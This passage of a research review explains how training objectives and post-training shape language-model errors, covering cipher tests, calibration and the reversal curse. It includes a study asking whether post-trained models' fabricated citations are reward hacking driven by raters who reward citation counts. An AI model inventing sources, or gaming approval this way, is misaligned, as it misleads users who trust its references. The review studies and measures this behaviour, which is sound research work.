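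In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues confirmed this with a smaller change. They kept the architecture and teacher forcing, but in some training examples they inserted a copy of a later piece of the path before the first step, enclosed in two special markers. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 200,000 examples and tested them on 5,000 new graphs. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five nodes, accuracy rose to 1.00 from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 respectively. After training, the models could write the path directly, without the inserted piece.

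Longer paths were harder. With two paths of ten nodes, the accuracy of direct answers stayed at about 0.50. When the model first wrote a piece of the later path for itself, accuracy reached 0.91 if the copied pieces in training had varied in length and position, but only 0.57 if they had come from a fixed position. Thankaraj and colleagues also tried a task that requires following a standard graph algorithm step by step, and accuracy on the largest graphs rose from 0.27 to 0.48. In the path-finding experiments, the researchers knew where the hard decision was and put the extra text there, but ordinary web pages don't have such places marked.

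Developers of general language models have tried a milder form of looking ahead, called multi-token prediction. Wyatt and colleagues describe the usual design, in which one shared network feeds several output heads and each head predicts a different future token. With $h_t$ for the shared network's output after token $t$, the probability of the next $k$ tokens is

$$P(x_{t+1},\ldots,x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(x_{t+i}\mid h_t)$$

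The product treats the tokens as independent once $h_t$ is fixed, which creates a new kind of error if the heads generate several tokens at once. Suppose a text continues with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. Two heads that each match these frequencies will produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. A system can avoid this by using the extra heads only during training and generating one token at a time.

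Wyatt and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 among the models that use multi-token prediction. That model still invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, so this change of objective doesn't eliminate invented facts, because predicting further ahead can't supply a date that the training text lacks.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that teacherless training learned three-digit addition from fewer examples than ordinary training, though reversing the digits of the answer reduced the number slightly further. They conjecture that the same failure could make models bad at plotting stories, because a model can learn to predict the resolution from the events before it without learning to plan those events around the resolution. They didn't test very large models, and they concede that a model whose pretraining included worked path-finding examples might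 solve the task. Chatbots that write a chain of thought can also work backwards from the goal before answering, which is the order that made the task easy.

### Facts in one direction

The order in which training text states a fact also affects what a model learns. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model can learn "A is B" without learning "B is A", which they called the reversal curse.

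This is unsurprising given the loss. Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The mayor of Oldbridge is Ada Finch" but never mentions her in any other way. Training penalises the network if it gives "Ada Finch" a low probability after "The mayor of Oldbridge is". It never tests the network's prediction after "Ada Finch is the mayor of", because that prefix doesn't occur. A network could therefore minimise its loss exactly and still name the wrong town. In path-finding, by contrast, the objective favours the right answer, but training fails to reach it. For reversed facts, stating each fact in both orders in the corpus would make the loss cover predictions in both directions.

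Another option is to change the direction of prediction. Diffusion language models, among which Wyatt and colleagues list LLaDA (2025), start with a noisy version of the whole output and refine all positions together over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. In one variant, the network learns to restore hidden tokens in a text from the remaining tokens on either side. It sometimes has to restore "Oldbridge" from text that includes "Ada Finch", so the loss covers both directions. This kind of model should therefore suffer less from the reversal curse.

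A diffusion model probably wouldn't invent fewer birthdays than a GPT, because the theorem of Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on the order in which a model writes. Comparing a diffusion model with a GPT of the same size, trained on the same text, would test both predictions well. Comparing two finished products would be less informative, since they also differ in their data and post-training.

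### How often a fact repeats

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, left the objective alone and changed the data. They wanted to test the 2024 bound by Kalai and Vempala, under which the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus the miscalibration, apart from small corrections. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.)

Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, each made up of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They drew these from distributions that made some facts more or less likely to repeat. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose as well.

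However, a bigram model, like the trigram model, also makes errors because it uses too little context. For example, it can give one film the genre of another by the same director. Models that used more context hallucinated less. So some errors come from a poor model, not from rare facts, although Miao and Kearns report that the overall relationship held for the better models too.

They then fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 and two of T5, a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder, on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave seven attributes, and the singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Again, the models hallucinated less and learned faster when more of the biographies were repeated.

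Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models less calibrated. They picked 5 per cent of the biographies at random and repeated each ten times, so that these made up about a third of the training text. When they did this in the last third of training, with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, the hallucination rate of the smaller T5 model fell by roughly 40 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

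This fits the theory, in which a poorly calibrated model can avoid falsehoods, but the lower rate may mean little to a user. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the model wrote freely. They warn that this measure is biased, because a model that keeps writing about the same 500 people will make fewer false statements without having learned more about the others.

Repetition late in training helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. The GPT-2 models improved by 8 to 10 per cent when the repetition came early, and repetition both early and late did little for any model. Miao and Kearns attribute the difference to the architectures, but this is a guess based on two models of each kind. Chatbots descend from the GPT design, so the 40 per cent result is not a good guide to how repetition would affect them.

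Repetition in the training data may also reduce how many discoveries a model makes. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the singleton rate in training sets for materials science and gene regulation, and counted a discovery when a model produced a correct result from a test set newer than its training data. More singletons led to more discoveries in two families of open models, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A developer who wants a model to propose new materials might therefore choose a training set with many singletons, which someone building a reference tool would avoid.

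### Learning facts and inventing them

Miao and Kearns started from pretrained transformers, which had already learned many other facts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so they could track how the model learned facts from the beginning. Their standard model was an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which appeared in newly worded biographies throughout training. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on wordings it hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

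The model learned in three phases. It first picked up the general frequencies, for example how common each birthplace was. Its loss then plateaued for a long time at the lowest level possible without information about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, that level would be $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats. The model began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

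During the plateau, the network was learning where to attend. To learn that a person was born in Shanghai, it has to connect an error at "Shanghai" with the person's name earlier in the text. Until attention links the two, the correction is spread over irrelevant words. To check this, Zucchet and colleagues started a new model and imposed on it the attention patterns of one that had already finished the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

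When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter, but the model then learned about the rare ones more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave the best results.

For people who weren't in the training text, the best a model can do is predict the general frequencies. The model did roughly that before it had learned any individual facts. As soon as it began to learn about the people in its training text, it also became confident about unseen people, though less so than about the people it had learned. If it gives one birthplace a probability of 60 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199, its average loss on unseen people is 6.2 nats, worse than the 5.3 it would get by predicting the general frequencies.

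The theorem doesn't predict this, because it covers a model that spreads its probability over many dates and then samples one, whereas this model was confident and wrong. The training objective didn't prevent the error because strangers never appeared in training and so added nothing to the loss. In a real corpus, new names appear constantly and this kind of confidence about them raises the loss, so the effect may well be weaker in a large model. The biographies also never contained "I don't know", so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have learned to tell strangers from people it had information about.

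Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained model on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new text didn't prevent the initial drop, but it helped the model recover. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention behaved the same way, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where the associations are stored.

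A chatbot could therefore get a fact wrong that its base model had right, because later training overwrote it. Fine-tuning on more of the original people did not cause this damage, so the cause seems to be teaching new facts. Developers who want a chatbot to give recent information have good reason to put that information in the context window rather than fine-tune the model on it.

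## Tests of finished models on tasks where probability should not matter

The experiments on small models leave open how far the training objective explains errors in the chatbots people use. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the pretraining objective to predict which questions would be hard for finished models, then tested the models on those questions. An extended version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2024 and covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models are old and their scores are out of date, but this is still the clearest attempt to predict a chatbot's errors from its training objective.

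### Reasoning from the training problem

McCoy and colleagues apply to language models a kind of reasoning biologists often use, which is to explain an animal by the problem it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and need to find them months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory, and they do outperform scrub jays, relatives that depend less on buried food. The same reasoning can explain weaknesses, as when some biologists blame back pain on the human spine being adapted from a body plan for walking on four legs. Pretraining fits a language model to predicting the next word of Internet text, and people then use it for other tasks, such as sorting lists or decoding messages. McCoy and colleagues expected the model's adaptation to next-word prediction to cause errors on these tasks.

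To say which errors, they use Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output satisfies

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate output fits the input, and the second is how probable the candidate is as a piece of text in general. If a task has exactly one correct output, the first factor is zero for everything else, so the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are never exact. Suppose a coded word stands for "chanted", and the network's estimates of the fit are 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed". If "changed" is 30 times as probable in that sentence, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 1.5, and the wrong word wins. With an estimate of 0.01 for "changed", the ratio would be 0.9 to 0.3, and the right word would win. (McCoy and colleagues don't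 claim that a model computes these two factors separately, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.)

They derive three predictions from this:

- Models should be more accurate when the correct output is probable text.
- They should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because a network that has met few examples of a task has poorer estimates of the fit.
- Probable inputs should help too, but less often, because a network can usually handle an unfamiliar input if it has learned the task.

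Each of the three claims is that one thing is harder for a model than another, not that the model can't do the harder one. McCoy and colleagues therefore used simple prompts without a chain of thought and set the temperature to zero.

### A cipher by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. Decoding "fgnl" with a shift of 13 means subtracting 13 from each letter's position and adding 26 if the result is less than 1. F is the 6th letter, and 6 − 13 + 26 is 19, so the first letter is S. The others are T, A and Y, which gives "stay". With a shift of 12, "stay" would be encoded as "efmk", and decoding it would mean subtracting 12 instead of 13.

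A person who can decode a message whose letters have been shifted 13 places in the alphabet can also decode one with a shift of 12. But members of online forums use the shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and it is over 100 times as common in Internet text as rot-12. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but under 3 per cent with any other shift. Given a rot-12 message that said "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Given a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities, it answered "To be or not to be". One would expect famous quotations from the formula when a network has almost no information about how well an answer fits the coded message, because the answer then depends almost entirely on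 how probable the text is in general.

Three sets of sentences varied the probability of the answer. The first came from a news site ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"). The second was the same sentences with some words swapped for improbable ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and the third was the second set with the words in each sentence shuffled ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

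| Task | What varied | Accuracy, probable or common version | Accuracy, improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Output probability | 51 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Reversing a list of words | Output probability | 97 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Output probability | 83 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task frequency | 42 per cent | 23 per cent |
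| Encoding into rot-13 | Input probability | 21 per cent | 11 per cent |

Many of the wrong answers were more ordinary than the right ones. When a message said that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded it as "were changed for security reasons". On messages built with one unlikely word in an otherwise likely sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one. A user would have trouble noticing such an error because the wrong version makes better sense.

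Tokenisation does not explain these failures well. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words, and the probable and improbable sentences had the same number of tokens.

### Pig Latin and temperatures

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". People disagree about what to add to words that start with a vowel. In the Pile, a large public collection of text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the rule that adds "-way" to such words, 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay", 8 of "-hay" and none of "-say". These versions treat most words identically, yet GPT-4's accuracy was 42 per cent with the most common version and 23 per cent with a rare one.

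For arithmetic they compared two functions:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{9}{5}x+32\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=\tfrac{7}{5}x+31$$

The first function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages contain pairs of numbers that fit it. The second has no special use. For $x=328$, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 for the first function. For the second it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2, which is too low even before adding 31, since the product alone is 459.2. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 also did reasonably well on the first and poorly on the second. The models may have stored individual temperature pairs or learned a routine for this one formula. Neither would help with the second function, which needs general arithmetic.

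Counting showed a similar pattern. Accuracy was often highest at multiples of ten, which people write more often than the numbers around them. GPT-4 answered 30 whether it was given 30 letters to count or 29.

As predicted, input probability had little effect in most tasks, but it had a large effect when the models were asked for public figures' birthdays. Birthdays are arbitrary facts in the sense of Kalai and colleagues' theorem, so a model must have been trained on text that gives the particular person's birthday. The models did better on better-known names.

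Some comparisons did not match the prediction. Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well whether or not the result was a likely word, and it could decode some ciphers that use rare shifts. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on all the cipher sentences, so that result is not evidence for or against the prediction.

### When the model writes out its steps

With simple prompts, GPT-4 had to start its answer immediately, so it might have failed because the network does a fixed amount of computation per token. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* by having models decode a word letter by letter before giving the answer. The test strings were all seven letters and two tokens long, ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and were encoded with every shift from 1 to 25.

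GPT-4's accuracy had been zero for most shifts without the written steps, and with them it averaged 32 per cent. On an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, it was nearly perfect. The model could therefore do the required arithmetic, and something else was causing most of its errors with letters. A statistical analysis of the results found three influences, each highly significant:

- Accuracy fell as the shift increased to 12 and recovered towards 25, as if decoding a letter took $\min(n, 26-n)$ small steps for a shift of $n$ and each step could go wrong. A shift of 25 is easy because one step forward undoes it.
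- Accuracy jumped at 13, which needs the most steps of all but is the most common shift in text.
- Accuracy was higher when the answer was a probable word. At a shift of 13, it was 70 per cent for the most probable group of words and 26 per cent for the least probable.

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. Each row of the table covers 100 words.

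| Shift and type of word | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 13, the letters GPT-4 wrote spelled the right word 16 times out of 100 in both groups, so the whole gap between 70 and 26 per cent arose when it joined the letters together. For instance, a model that has written S, T, A and Z may answer "STAY", which is right if the Z was a mistake but wrong if the answer should be "STAZ". At a shift of 4, GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps in 34 of 74 cases when the answer was a probable word, and in 1 of 79 when it was not.

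Writing out the steps still improved accuracy. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without steps. They conclude that GPT-4 was neither purely recalling answers nor purely following a rule. Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed similar trends.

### The follow-up with o1-preview

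In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a long chain of thought. If the errors came from next-word prediction, this further training might weaken them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests a month later in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*

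Output probability still affected o1-preview's accuracy. When decoding ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought but disclosed its length in tokens, which gave a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks in this part of the study, o1-preview tended to use more of these tokens when the answer was improbable.

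The effect of task frequency mostly shrank with o1-preview, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks where earlier models had shown large gaps. But when both scores are near 100 per cent, the test may be too easy to show which version is harder (a ceiling effect). McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", so that the first letter no longer determined their order, o1-preview was clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical sorting. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the sentences were less probable, though it did equally well on both with probable sentences.

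Forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first barely lowered o1-preview's accuracy (99.9 against 100 per cent), but took far more thinking tokens. The model also used far more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13. For Pig Latin and the linear functions, neither accuracy nor token use showed a clear difference. Further training may have removed the effect on those tasks, or the tests may have been too easy to detect it.

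McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which a reasoning model could still favour probable answers. The text of its chain of thought could drift towards probable words, as happened with GPT-4. Or the model could compare several lines of reasoning and select those that end in a plausible answer. The researchers couldn't check either explanation because they had no access to the chains of thought.

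### Models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that had other aims and mostly used older or smaller models.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) reused the cipher words in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, which presents a method for generating better prompts. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5 per cent of the words. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, decoded 93.6 per cent at low reasoning effort and 98.4 per cent at high effort, or all but 10 of 625. These scores are far above GPT-4's 32 per cent, but Chen and colleagues used only the most probable group of words, so their results don't test the effect of output probability. The o3-mini scores are also again close to 100 per cent. For individual shifts, they report how much their prompts improved on plain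 step-by-step reasoning. In the largest ordinary models, the improvement was greater for the less common shifts, which suggests that these shifts had still been causing more errors.

GPT-4o was also sensitive to whether the answer made sense. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that its best results with a shift of 12 were 36 per cent on natural text and 20 per cent on random text. One of its errors resembles "STAY" for "STAZ". With a shift of 3, "udnler coptzh" decodes to "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o answered "ranker zlmqwe". It turned the first string into an English word and correctly decoded the second, which isn't close to any English word.

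*Rashid* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, in a study of how models learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt. Given enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, the model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English, and its translations were poor. Most cipher puzzles online are probably in English, so the formula would predict this guess. But the test didn't vary probability while keeping difficulty constant, so the result is only suggestive.

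Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure such preferences directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Their method treats a model's log-probability for each answer as the sum of a fixed preference, the evidence in the prompt and some noise. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so averaging over many strings reveals the preference. All three models preferred some of the 26 possible shifts to others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. These models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the experiment measured preferences, not errors. A general preference for certain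 numbers, whatever the question, could produce much the same result.

### How much the objective explains

People favour likely answers too. They read predictable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised than on similar new ones. McCoy and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether the effects are specific to language models. They suspect that people are less affected, because a person can hold a rule in mind and apply it to any shift. That is plausible for someone with time to work it out on paper, but it remains a guess. If people turned out to be just as sensitive to probability, the predictions about chatbots would still hold, but the results would be weaker evidence of anything peculiar to next-word prediction.

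A more serious problem is that these tests don't separate the effects of the objective from those of the data. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner to how common a task is. Like Kalai and colleagues' theorem, their argument from Bayes' rule doesn't depend on predicting words from left to right. Changing the data might also remove an effect without changing the objective. If developers pretrained a GPT on a corpus in which rot-12 was as common as rot-13, the theory predicts that the gap in performance between them would disappear. The results are good evidence that fitting a model to text affects its performance on tasks that have nothing to do with probability, but they are weak evidence against using next-word prediction to fit it.

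The tested models had also been through post-training. McCoy and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because pretraining is much longer, and they conjecture that pretraining therefore shapes a model more. But o1-preview's results on rare tasks suggest that length alone doesn't determine which stage has more influence.

The theory is also fairly hard to refute. McCoy and colleagues argue that any setting with the predicted gap supports their claims, even if a model does perfectly in other settings. This is fair for a claim that some questions are harder than others, but it means that a high score can never count against the theory. A better test is a task on which a model gets, say, 60 per cent right, and where the rare version is otherwise no harder than the common one. Equal scores on the two versions would contradict the prediction. McCoy and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks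 on which they expected models to fail, so the size of the gaps doesn't show how many everyday errors have this cause.

A chatbot that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a short program, which shifts letters in the same way whether or not the result makes sense. McCoy and colleagues found informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better. They take this as support for their argument, since they expected a program to succeed where a text predictor struggles. They also wrote that running code "seems to be necessary", but o3-mini's results weaken that claim, at least for probable words. A program also helps only when the task has an exact rule. A chatbot copying out a blurred handwritten letter has no such rule, so if the writer used an odd word on purpose, the chatbot may still replace it with a more probable one.

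## The same models before and after post-training

McCoy and colleagues tested finished chatbots, so they could not tell how much pretraining and the later stages each contributed to an error. Researchers can separate the two by giving the same questions to a base model and to the chatbot built from it. Both have the same architecture, tokeniser and pretraining corpus, so a difference in their errors comes from post-training or from how the researchers presented the questions. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved between stages, and researchers can test these to find the stage at which an error appears.

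How a question is asked affects the comparison. A base model may not answer a bare question, so researchers often put a few solved examples before it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data, because most stages of post-training change both.

### Calibration

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability each version assigned to A, B, C and D. It grouped these probabilities by size and compared the probabilities in each group with the share of its options that were correct. The average gap, called the calibration error, was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

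OpenAI's plot covers all four options of each question, including those the model gave little probability. If the 7.4-point error does too, the gap between probability and accuracy is probably larger for the chosen answer. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 97 per cent and each other option 1 per cent, and the chosen answer is right 80 per cent of the time. The gap is 17 points for the chosen answer and 5.7 for each other option, or 8.5 on average. The two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model had not become worse at answering them.

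The probability of a single token isn't enough to measure a model's confidence in a longer answer. A model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so its confidence in Paris is spread over several strings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence is 70 per cent. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

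Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by the loss. Suppose that a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering the probability of all its favourite answers until they total 60 per cent would reduce the loss by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

nats per question. Pretraining should not leave such an easy improvement unused, provided that the network can work out, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. With a chain of thought it often can't, and base models that wrote out their steps were indeed poorly calibrated in mathematics. To test this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's own answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

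The argument applies only to training on cross-entropy, which supervised fine-tuning also uses, so supervised fine-tuning should harm calibration less than training on preferences. In one family built on the Mistral 7B model, the supervised version was better calibrated than the version further trained with direct preference optimisation. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions being followed, damaged calibration significantly, and that RLHF afterwards added little further harm. The harm grew as fine-tuning went on, which suggests a way to reconcile the two results. Repeated passes over a small set of examples push the probability of their answers towards 1, which lowers the training loss but makes the model overconfident on new questions. Calibration therefore depends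 on the amount of data and the length of training as well as the objective.

Part of the measured loss of calibration may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) observes that tuned models often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the probability of their first token is little indication of whether the answer is right. It also notes that earlier tests used tuned models only in that format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided the first-token problem by using whole answers, and still found overconfidence.

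Post-training can also make answers more accurate. TruthfulQA is a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher on it than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw a large improvement after RLHF. RLHF can make a model repeat fewer common misconceptions if the raters prefer true answers. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data overlapped with the test, so part of the gain could come from memorisation.

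### Invented citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) followed fabricated citations through all the training stages. The hypothesis was that raters seldom look up references, so a fabricated one earns as much approval as a real one. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Each domain had 100 questions with well-known sources, 100 with real but obscure sources, and 100 for which no correct source existed. Naboulsi put every question to twelve checkpoints, four each from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, which build on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The four were the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after preference optimisation, and the final release.

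Each checkpoint answered questions under four prompts: the question alone, the question with a request for at least two academic citations, the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and the question with a request for a long answer but no mention of sources. This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in literature and case-law databases, and a language model with web search checked those the program could not confirm. A wrong year counted as a slip, but a real title with another work's authors counted as a fabrication. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

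On the obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 per cent for the base models to 56.7 per cent at the last stage. Across all questions, the odds of a fabricated answer (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rose after supervised fine-tuning to 10 times those of the base models. After preference optimisation they were 17 times those of the base models, and they were no higher at the final stage. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the largest increase came with new data rather than with a reward.

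The base models' low rate of invented references is also largely due to how seldom they gave references when asked, rather than to caution. Only 5.3 per cent of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, compared with 76.3 per cent for the final version.

The clearest result is about the prompt. The table gives the estimated percentage of fabricated answers, including estimates from a second analysis that Naboulsi ran after adding three more checkpoints.

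| Models | Question only | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first analysis | 9.0 | 0.8 | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, first analysis | 34.2 | 73.7 | +39.5 |
| Base, with added checkpoints | 11.9 | 10.1 | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, with added checkpoints | 35.2 | 74.9 | +39.8 |

The request therefore moved the two groups apart by 47.8 points in the first analysis and 41.5 in the second. Longer answers don't explain this, because in the first analysis post-trained models fabricated 28 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer. The base models' drop is less certain, because it held for the original three but not for the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B. That model rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent, much like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi couldn't say why.

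Part of the rise comes from the number of citations. If each citation has a 40 per cent chance of being invented, an answer with one citation counts as fabricated 40 per cent of the time, and an answer with three citations does so 78 per cent of the time. In the second analysis, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the interaction from 6.75 to 2.28.

Neither analysis supported Naboulsi's prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model has probably not memorised it. In the first, the odds of fabrication rose only 1.09 times as fast per stage as on the well-known questions, a difference within the margin of error. In the second, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The first analysis had a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, and the second had an 83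 per cent chance.

A further experiment supports a weaker form of the idea. Naboulsi trained a preference model on surface features of the citations in Tülu answers, without telling it whether the cited works existed. On new pairs from OLMo 2, it scored the final version's answer above the base model's 86 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 per cent. A rater who only counts references would therefore favour the model that fabricates more. We don't know whether the raters behind these models did this.

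Instruction-following could explain the main result just as well. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two references when asked for two, even if it can recall none and was never rewarded for fake scholarship. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The measurements are also rough. The study is a preprint by one author, who labelled all the hand-checked citations alone. In a sample of 150, about 78 per cent of the citations that the automatic check flagged as fabricated were fabricated, and it caught about 78 per cent of the fabrications. Naboulsi also found that the check had accepted too many citations as real, and corrected for this. Without the correction, the 47.8-point figure falls to 33.5. All the models have between 8 and 72 billion parameters and openly available weights, so the rates are weak evidence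 about leading commercial chatbots.

### New facts in fine-tuning

In Naboulsi's figures, much of the change occurs during supervised fine-tuning. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning for GPT-4, had already offered a theory in 2023 of how that stage could cause hallucination. He argued that example answers teach a model to answer whether or not it has the information, as when a contractor looks up a birthday to write the example.

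Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what these examples do. They first checked which facts a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already held. They asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples, each time taking the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact counted as unknown if the correct answer never appeared, and as highly known if the most probable answer was always right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts.

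The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,a-8.3\,b$$

Here $a$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $b$ is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. If the training set is half known and half unknown facts, a model that has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones should score 40.1 per cent. Once it has learned the rest of the unknown facts, it should score 36.4 per cent.

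The damage extended to facts that the model had known well. The table shows accuracy on highly known test facts after fine-tuning on a single kind of fact, both for a short run that stopped at the best validation score and for a run of 50 passes over the data.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Short run, per cent | 50 passes, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 98.4 | 97.5 |
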